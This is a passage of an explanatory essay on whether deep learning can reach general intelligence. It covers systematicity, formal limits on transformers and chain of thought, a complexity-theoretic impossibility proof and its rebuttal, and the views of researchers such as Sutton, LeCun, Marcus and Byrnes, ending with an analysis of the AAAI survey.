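Another argument for success is that the brain is a physical network of cells and is generally intelligent, so a physical network can be generally intelligent. This is hard to deny unless you think intelligence depends on something non-physical.

The argument shows that no law of nature forbids a generally intelligent network. It also helps to test arguments that deep learning must fail. Any such argument that implies no network of any kind could think must contain a mistake, because it would also rule out the brain.

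But the argument doesn't show that today's networks will reach general intelligence, because brain cells and artificial units are very different. One could reply that if the brain's responses depend continuously on its inputs and its present state, the universal approximation theorem ensures that some artificial network approximates them. That network might be too large to build, though, and there might be no practical way to train it. Brains got their wiring from evolution and growth as well as learning, so their existence doesn't show that training on data would be enough.

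*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, that human thought is a form of computation, which would make it possible in principle for a machine to think like a person. But it argues that no one could build such a machine in practice by training it on examples of human behaviour.

### Whoever understands "John loves Mary"

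Fodor had made his own case against neural networks in 1988, with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. In outline, the argument of Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* goes like this:

1. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Human thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think related things.
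2. A mind that builds thoughts from symbols would have this property. If it has symbols for John, Mary and loving, and a rule for combining them, it has everything it needs for both sentences. Such a system of symbols is a "language of thought".
3. Units and weighted connections don't guarantee the property. Somebody could build a network with a unit for "John loves Mary" and nothing for "Mary loves John".
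4. So describing the mind as a network doesn't explain why people are systematic.

The difference grows quickly with vocabulary. With 100 names and the verb "loves", there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 sentences in which one person loves another. Someone who knows the names, the verb and the rule understands them all, but a network with a separate unit for each sentence would have to learn each one separately.

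*Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma for anyone who offers networks as a theory of the mind. If the theory can't explain systematicity, it is inadequate. If it explains systematicity by having the network implement a language of thought, it is no longer an alternative to the symbolic theory.

This is a real problem for psychologists who want such an alternative, but not for engineers who want AGI. If a network learned to build thoughts from symbols, it would still be a deep learning system, and it could be as systematic as a person. (Building the symbols in by hand is a separate proposal.)

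*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn never claimed that networks can't implement human abilities. A single systematic network would therefore not refute them, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would contradict their main criticism.

### Practising on words that change their meaning

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed in *Nature* in 2023 that they had such a method. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning a new one. *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024) describes how it works. The network is a transformer, and each training episode gives it some instructions with the correct responses, followed by an instruction it has to carry out itself. A made-up episode might go like this:

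- "Tib" means a red dot.
- "Mog" means a blue dot.
- "Tib zop" means three red dots.
- What does "mog zop" mean?

The answer is three blue dots. Lake and Baroni assigned the meanings of the basic words at random in each episode, so "tib" might mean a green dot in the next one, and memorising its meaning doesn't help. The network does well only if it works out what the words mean from the examples and combines them correctly. After training, it can do this with new words through in-context learning.

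The network achieved high accuracy on systematic generalisation tasks from two established tests, SCAN and COGS. In SCAN, it had to produce the sequence of actions that a command such as "jump twice" describes, and in COGS, the logical structure of a sentence. Lake and Baroni also gave people and the network the same task, which was to learn invented instructions from a few examples, and the network generalised much as people did.

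*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) makes three objections. Lake and Baroni report only how their network behaves, without showing that their training guarantees systematic behaviour or explaining why it emerges. Their method is very sensitive to the details of the training episodes and generalises worse outside them than an established form of meta-learning. The trained network also still makes unsystematic mistakes. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* likewise found several examples that the network could not handle reliably.

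Demanding a guarantee makes sense for explaining why all normal people are systematic, but it is too strict for AGI, since an engineer needs only a system that is systematic in practice. The network's mistakes matter more, because they suggest that training taught it to combine words in familiar kinds of episode without teaching it a fully general method. But these are experimental findings about one way of training one kind of network, so they can't show that every other way must fail.

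### How much can a transformer do in one pass?

Computer scientists have proved stricter limits for transformers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of sequential steps whether its input has ten words or ten thousand. Each layer can do many calculations at once, but some problems seem to need more sequential steps as they get longer.

Suppose you have a list of flights and want to know whether you can get from Leeds to Lima with any number of changes. You could mark every airport you can reach with one flight, then with two, and so on. Routes with more flights take more rounds to find.

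*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs, most of which compare transformers with circuits made of logic gates. The most important class of circuits here is TC⁰, whose circuits have a fixed depth, so a signal passes through at most a set number of gates, however long the input. They may use "and", "or" and "not" gates, as well as majority gates, which switch on when more than half of their inputs are on. The number of gates may grow only as a polynomial in the input's length n, such as n² or n³.

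A transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, whatever its weights. The proof replaces each calculation in a layer with a small circuit, using majority gates to compute attention's averages. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too.

This result assumes that the transformer stores its numbers with a precision that grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. If the precision is fixed, the transformer can do only what circuits without majority gates can do. Such circuits provably can't determine whether most of the digits in a long string of ones and zeros are ones.

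It is less certain that a transformer can't solve the flight problem in a single pass. *Let Me Think!* (2025) treats the theory as evidence that a transformer of fixed depth can't solve it directly. The theory isn't a proof, because nobody has shown that TC⁰ leaves out any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, though most computer scientists believe it leaves some out.

Some limits don't depend on that belief. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) with the first unconditional limits for transformers that have several layers and generate text. These limits depend on the product of the number of attention heads (the separate attention operations in each layer), the length of the lists of numbers, and the number of bits in each number.

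Results about simplified transformers may not apply to real ones. In 2020 Hahn proved that if each position can attend only to its best match, a transformer can't tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. But *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* notes that two layers of ordinary attention, which mixes many positions, can do it.

### What writing out the steps changes

Current language models rarely have to answer in a single pass, because they run all their layers again for each token of a chain of thought. The table gives results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collected for an input of length n.

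| Reasoning steps written out | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n (10 steps for 1,000 tokens) | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Only problems that take a computer at most about n² steps |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

The proofs for the last two rows show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols. A transformer has no tape, so it writes down what the machine does at each step and uses that record as its memory. Suppose the record so far is:

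1. At cell 0, write A and move right.
2. At cell 1, write B and move right.
3. At cell 2, write C and move left.

The transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's current position: 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. It then finds the last time the machine was at cell 1, which was step 2. The machine wrote B there, so it now reads B.

Adding layers helps too. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can solve the flight problem if its depth grows in proportion to log n. This is plausible because each round can double the length of the routes found. If you know every pair of airports that two flights connect, you can join those routes to find the pairs that four flights connect, and ten doublings cover routes of 1,024 flights. Widening the layers instead helps much less, since a transformer whose width grows only polynomially stays in TC⁰. Reusing the same layers, as HRM does, adds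 depth without adding weights.

*Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) compares these two remedies on one type of problem, in which the answers to small questions feed into larger ones. A transformer of fixed depth can solve such problems by writing out about n tokens. Without writing out steps, a transformer needs a depth proportional to log n.

These proofs remove an obstacle, but they don't show that deep learning will succeed. Like universal approximation, they show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites one result that goes a little further. It shows that transformers can imitate any Turing machine if they write out their steps, even when they are limited to tasks that an idealised learning procedure could recover from all the examples up to some length. Gradient descent on real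 data differs from that procedure, so the result doesn't show that actual training would succeed.

Real models also store numbers with fixed precision and have a limited context, so strictly speaking they can't imitate every Turing machine, but neither can a laptop, because its memory is limited. The limit on a single pass is therefore a good reason to have models write out their reasoning, but it is weak evidence that transformers can't reason.

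### Is learning human behaviour too hard for any machine?

Van Rooij and colleagues offer the most ambitious proof that deep learning must fail. It applies to every learning method, present or future, and assumes that the engineer has ideal conditions.

Their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has access to perfect examples of how people behave. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. A situation is a string of up to n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) contains those that would be human-like in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, small enough for her computer's memory, that meets this condition:

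chance that A's behaviour is in B(s) ≥ (size of B(s) ÷ size of B) + ε

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε is a small improvement on it. This improvement may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some inverse polynomial such as 1/n². Suppose 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. With n = 100 and ε = 1/n², the program needs to succeed only 25.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method also needs only a small chance of finding such a program.

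Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and argue that it is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in time that grows only polynomially with the input length n. When n is 100, the polynomial n³ is a million, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. More exactly, they argue that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would also provide fast methods for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

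Their proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved to be intractable in 2022. You receive samples that pair a string of n bits with a single bit, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some small, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no small program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to determine which is the case. The argument then goes as follows:

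1. Suppose somebody has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each single bit as the human behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new samples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist, because the only alternative was that nothing works. If it doesn't beat chance, conclude that no program does.
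5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no fast solution exists, there can't be a fast method for AI-by-Learning.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human only because people don't test them hard enough. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language or reasoning. They also rule out building a mind one ability at a time, since a fast way to make the parts and combine them would be a fast way to make the whole.

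### Are the examples really human?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the mistake in step 2. The supposed method learns from human behaviour, but the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on those samples, so the contradiction does not follow. The proof does show that no fast method can learn from every possible source of data, but computer scientists already knew that.

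Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto shows that the same reasoning would rule out things machines can already do. Nothing in the mathematics depends on the examples being human, so you could replace them with the labelled photographs in ImageNet and "prove" that no machine can learn to classify those, which networks learned to do more than a decade ago. The reasoning would even "prove" that a machine can't learn to tell light pictures from dark ones.

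Hard problems often have easy cases. Planning the shortest tour of many cities is NP-hard, for example, but if all the cities lie along one straight road, you just drive from one end to the other and back. Human behaviour is also far from arbitrary. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and natural images have a structure that convolutional networks are well suited to learn. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language research, summarises the theorem with the important qualification that it holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The inductive biases of real learners are such assumptions.

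Van Rooij and colleagues have a partial defence, because they allow only sources of data that a fast program could imitate. Human behaviour would be such a source if thought is an efficient computation. Guerzhoy considers this restriction much too weak, because a fast program can also produce strings that no person would ever write, or scramble its inputs with a cryptographic function designed to prevent anyone from recovering them.

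They could also argue that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary after all, because a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that people really carry out arbitrary algorithms. He adds that examples may be much easier to learn from if they include the written working. If they leave it out, some behaviour may be impossible to predict, such as messages encoded with a secret key. But other people couldn't predict those messages either, so failing to predict them would not show that a system lacks human-level intelligence.

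The theorem also can't show that a particular existing system must fail on situations of a particular size, because NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows as inputs get longer. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless claim that existing systems don't meet even the researchers' own very low standard. That is hard to believe of language models, which predict the next word in human writing far better than chance.

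Children are also a problem for the argument, since they learn to behave like human beings from a limited sample of other people's behaviour. If inherited biases make that possible, the important question is whether engineers can give a network good enough biases, which the theorem doesn't address.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. He accepts that people may never find the right inductive biases, but he sees no proof that they can't.

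## What do researchers think is missing?

Nobody has proved whether deep learning will reach general intelligence, so researchers have to judge from its record. Some think present systems mainly need more computing power. Others think these systems lack something specific, such as a way to learn from experience, a part of the brain's design, explicit symbols or a model of the physical world.

### Mostly computing power

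In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, who helped to develop temporal-difference learning, made the best-known argument for relying on computing power. He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Chess programs built on human understanding of the game lost to programs that used deep search, and the same happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

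Sutton's argument depends on computation getting cheaper. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, it grows about 100-fold in ten years. If a hand-built trick improves results as much as ten times the computing power would, a rival without the trick can match today's result in five years. The trick might still help on the faster computers, but Sutton observed that built-in knowledge usually stops helping and can hold back further progress. He recommends building in only search and learning, which are methods for finding things out, and not our ideas about space or objects.

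The heads of two leading laboratories expect a lot from present methods. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in January that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that we are already starting to move past human-level AGI. Fortune (2025) pointed out that such predictions also help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computers and energy.

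Their best evidence is the speed of recent progress. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the best score under standard conditions rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in December. But the companies disclose too little for outsiders to tell how much of that gain came from computing power and how much from new training data or methods.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI and guessed that it might take one or two more breakthroughs. He wanted systems that learn from a few examples, keep learning, remember for longer, and reason and plan better. His definition of AGI includes every human cognitive ability, even the creativity of great scientists and artists. A system that proved a famous conjecture wouldn't meet that definition, because he thinks coming up with one is much harder.

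The bitter lesson doesn't rule out borrowing from the brain. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks still build in convolution, an idea that goes back to research on the visual cortex. So a simple, general bias can remain useful as computers improve, even if detailed knowledge doesn't. Somebody could refute the view that computation is nearly all we need only by building a system with more built-in structure that beats a plain network and keeps its lead as both get 10, 100 and 1,000 times more computation.

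### Learning from experience

People often cite Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to build larger language models, but Sutton doubts that these models will lead to general intelligence. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they use it to absorb human knowledge, and the internet holds a limited amount of that knowledge.

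In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not how the world will respond. In reinforcement learning, a reward shows whether an action was good, but ordinary conversation gives a language model no such signal. The model's weights also don't change when something unexpected happens after its release.

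Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed add the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any mind or simulation that nobody can teach a system everything in advance. A new employee, for instance, has to learn on the job what a particular client likes. Javed also doubts that developers can solve the problem by generating artificial training data. To make good data for a drone that steers by echoes, as a bat does, they would first need an expert who knew how to fly one.

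Patel replied that imitation could provide the starting point for learning from experience. A program that writes random symbols will practically never produce a valid proof, so it gets no rewards to learn from. If a model that has read a lot of mathematics succeeds once in 100 attempts, it can learn from that success. Sutton accepts that starting with human knowledge isn't necessarily bad, but says it always has been in practice, because researchers become attached to that knowledge. AlphaZero improved on the earlier AlphaGo by learning without human games.

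Patel seems right about mathematics, where this combination has worked very well. Sutton answers that mathematics has known rules, whereas in the physical world a system has to discover the consequences of its actions. That difference is real, but his claim that language models don't adjust to surprises is too strong. The best ones learn what unfamiliar actions do in ARC-AGI-3 games, although they don't keep that knowledge in their weights.

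Sutton thinks catastrophic forgetting can be cured if every weight has its own step size. In the earlier example of the light and the tone, learning the second task halved the unit's response to the light because both weights changed by the same amount. If the tone's weight has ten times the step size of the light's, the light's weight ends at about 0.91 and the tone's at about −0.91, so the unit's response to the light alone is still about 0.91. The network would have to learn the step sizes as well as the weights.

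He would also add new units with random weights throughout training, because he thinks networks gradually lose the variety they start with. Javed says developers would have to train a new language model to use these methods, rather than simply apply them to an existing one. He and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop such systems, so they have a commercial interest too. Their case would be much weaker if a model with frozen weights could learn a new job over several months as well as a person does, using only notes and a long context.

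### Parts of the brain that nobody has copied

Sutton told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Anthony Zador and a large group of neuroscientists and AI researchers take a similar view in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). They argue that language and abstract thought are recent additions to much older abilities to sense and move, which humans share with other animals. They want AI researchers to study how brains produce those abilities, a programme they call NeuroAI.

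Some researchers propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to act as skilfully as a real one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump between trees. This would test abilities that language models don't need for chatting or proving theorems.

Engineers might pass the test without learning anything more from neuroscience. If a robot squirrel controlled by an ordinary transformer passed, that would count heavily against the programme. Robots still have trouble with things animals find easy, which supports Zador and colleagues' claim that something is missing. But this doesn't show that the missing part will come from biology, and systems such as HRM and Dragon Hatchling have provided little evidence that it will.

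Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a more specific proposal. In his series of posts *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into a general learner, which includes the cortex and starts with almost no knowledge, and innate circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus, which set its goals. The genome can't connect fear to the cells that represent spiders, because it can't know in advance which cells those will be. Byrnes's solution works roughly like this:

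1. An innate circuit detects something small that scuttles, and triggers fear.
2. The cortex separately learns to recognise spiders, webs and the word "spider".
3. Part of the learner trains itself to predict the fear from whatever the cortex is representing at the time.
4. Later, the thought of a spider is enough to cause some fear, even though the innate circuit has detected nothing.

On this account, an AI wouldn't need human instincts to be intelligent, because its developers could choose its rewards. But they lack the cortex's learning algorithm. Byrnes expects this algorithm to be fairly simple, which would fit the small size of the genome.

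Byrnes and Zador both look to biology, but Zador thinks most animal behaviour comes from innate wiring, while Byrnes thinks the cortex learns nearly everything. Evidence that the cortex starts with a lot of specific knowledge would seriously weaken Byrnes's account. The main objection to his account for now is that nobody has found the algorithm he thinks the cortex uses to learn, so nobody can test whether it would do better than existing ones.

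### Aeroplanes don't flap their wings

People often reply to such proposals that engineers built aeroplanes without copying how birds flap, so they can build intelligence without copying brains. Dileep George, a co-founder of the brain-inspired AI company Vicarious, answers that you still have to know which principles of flight matter.

For flight, engineers can write the main principle down:

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

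The lift coefficient depends mostly on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. Doubling the speed quadruples the lift, no matter how the wing reaches that speed. Birds get their forward thrust by flapping, but a propeller works too, so engineers could leave flapping out. But after watching birds twist their wings to keep their balance, the Wright brothers made their aeroplane's wings twist too.

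Nobody has an equation like this for intelligence. Chollet's formula defines what to measure, but not how to build a system that scores well. So engineers can't yet say which features of the brain are necessary for intelligence, as the shape of a wing is for flight, and which are unnecessary, like flapping. George's answer is therefore good, but it doesn't show that studying brains is the best way to find the principles. The Wrights also tested model wings in a wind tunnel, and the nearest equivalent in AI is an ablation.

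### Explicit symbols and programs

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that intelligence needs explicit symbols, including variables that can stand for anything. One of his examples is a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers:

1. The training examples are all even numbers, such as 0110 and 1010, so the last digit is always 0.
2. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its input. The last input is always 0, so the weights leading from it never change.
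3. The network learns to output 0 as the last digit every time.
4. Given 1111, it typically answers 1110.

Most people would answer 1111. A rule with a variable, such as "the output equals the input, whatever the input is", also gives 1111. But the example doesn't prove that a network needs such a rule, because a suitable inductive bias would be enough here. If the network used the same weights for every digit, as a convolutional network does across an image, whatever it learned about the first three digits would apply to the fourth.

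Marcus favours hybrid systems that combine networks with explicit rules and knowledge. Chollet wants to combine networks with a search for programs. He thinks networks are good at quick, intuitive guesses about what looks promising, but exact reasoning requires finding a program that fits the facts. Search alone soon becomes impossible as programs get longer. With 50 basic operations, there are about 312 million programs of five steps and almost 100 million billion of ten. If a network could narrow the choice to three operations at each step, only 59,049 ten-step programs would remain. In 2025 Chollet co-founded the company Ndea to work on this.

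Several of the best recent results relied on explicit symbols. Many of the mathematical results that OpenAI published in October 2026 came with proofs written in Lean, and the winners of the ARC-AGI-3 contest used a model that writes Python. Marcus and Chollet can fairly claim this as support. However, networks trained by gradient descent wrote those proofs and programs, and nobody had built a symbolic system into them. To that extent, deep learning now includes what Marcus and Chollet said it lacked. The networks do rely on symbols outside themselves, but so does a person doing long division on paper, and we still credit that person with the answer.

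Researchers could test whether intelligence needs explicit programs, as Marcus and Chollet argue, by giving a model the same unfamiliar problems with and without the ability to run code. If the model did almost as well without code, programs would be useful but not necessary. If it failed without code whenever a problem needed more than a few exact steps, Marcus and Chollet would be right, even though a network can learn to write the programs.

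### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun told AFP in early 2025 that making language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, Fortune reported. He left Meta that November and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs to build an alternative.

LeCun said at Davos that language models succeed because language is easy. They can pass the bar exam, but in January 2026 there were still no domestic robots and no cars that could drive themselves everywhere. According to Kahn, LeCun thinks the missing part is a world model, which predicts the consequences of an action before the system takes it. He can't see how a system could plan without one. He wants to train world models on video and have them predict objects and concepts instead of pixels.

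He argued earlier that small errors build up as a language model writes, as they do over the many moves of a long Tower of Hanoi solution. But this assumes the model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often abandon an approach that isn't working and start again, and a proof checker can reject a bad step before the model goes on.

The claim about world models is harder to assess, partly because "world model" can mean several things. A language model that plans a route through an unfamiliar game must predict what its actions will do in that game. But grid games are far simpler than a kitchen, so evidence from robots is more relevant to LeCun's claim. A household robot that worked reliably in new homes after learning mostly from text and still pictures would be strong evidence against it.

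Watching video may not be enough either. AAAI (2025), a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that an agent can't learn how to act by passively watching. It says that an agent with a body can test what causes what, but that a body isn't strictly necessary for learning causes. V-JEPA 2 fits the argument about passive watching, since it needed recordings of robot arms before it could plan their movements. Sutton would agree that watching isn't enough, because he wants systems to learn from their own actions.

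### Is the network itself the obstacle?

Some researchers think that adding to deep learning won't help because its basic design is wrong for AGI. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, calls neural networks a poor basis for it. Jérémie Sublime, a computer scientist at the French engineering school ISEP, gives several reasons, most of which have good answers:

- Fixed inputs and outputs. A network can use only the formats its designers chose. But human eyes and fingers are fixed too, and text is a very flexible format. A model that can write commands can operate any program that accepts them.
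- Retraining. Sublime says that any change to a network's design means training it again from scratch. SpikingBrain is a counterexample, because its developers changed the attention in a trained transformer and kept most of what it knew.
- Goals without a slope. Backpropagation needs an error that changes smoothly, but a game is simply won or lost. Reinforcement learning gets around this by having the network choose moves with certain probabilities, then raising the probabilities of moves that led to wins. The probabilities change smoothly even though the result doesn't.
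- Shrinking gains. He argues that each round of further training helps a fixed design less, so improvement must stop. But gains can shrink towards zero and still add up to any total, as ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … does. Even if improvement stops, it may stop above the human level, as it did in Go.

Sublime also says that gradient descent leaves no place for hard rules. That is true of training, but a trained model can still write a program that follows such rules exactly.

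His evidence was stronger when he wrote. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat professional players at the video game StarCraft II, could at first play only on maps it knew, while even human beginners can switch maps. He also took the need for separate systems for games, pictures and conversation as proof that AI wasn't general. Models that talk, write code and play unfamiliar games have since weakened that argument. His complaint that networks need huge amounts of data still holds.

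### What the survey asked

The most cited survey on this question is part of the AAAI report. About 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. According to The Decoder, the weaknesses the report identifies in current systems include long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events and causal reasoning.

475 people took part. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and a fifth were students. They could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on embodied AI. The margin of error for the 76% would be about 4 points if all 475 had answered the AGI question and about 7 points if only 31% had, so it would remain a majority in both cases. A bigger concern is that people who chose to take part may not be typical of AI researchers.

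Selection matters even more for the question on symbols, because only slightly over 55% of participants chose to answer questions on reasoning. AAAI reports that 61.8% of those respondents, or about a third of the whole sample, thought human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic techniques. The 50% figure is also ambiguous. A language model that writes a short program and runs it could count as mostly neural or mostly symbolic, depending on whether you count the parts of the system or the steps it takes.

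The AGI question covered all current approaches, not just language models, although news reports often treat the result as a verdict on language models. LeCun, Sutton, Marcus and Zador could all have answered "unlikely" for different reasons. So the 76% shows that most respondents thought something was missing, but not that they agreed on what. They answered before the report came out in March 2025, a year before ARC-AGI-3 and well before the proofs of autumn 2026, so some may have changed their minds since.
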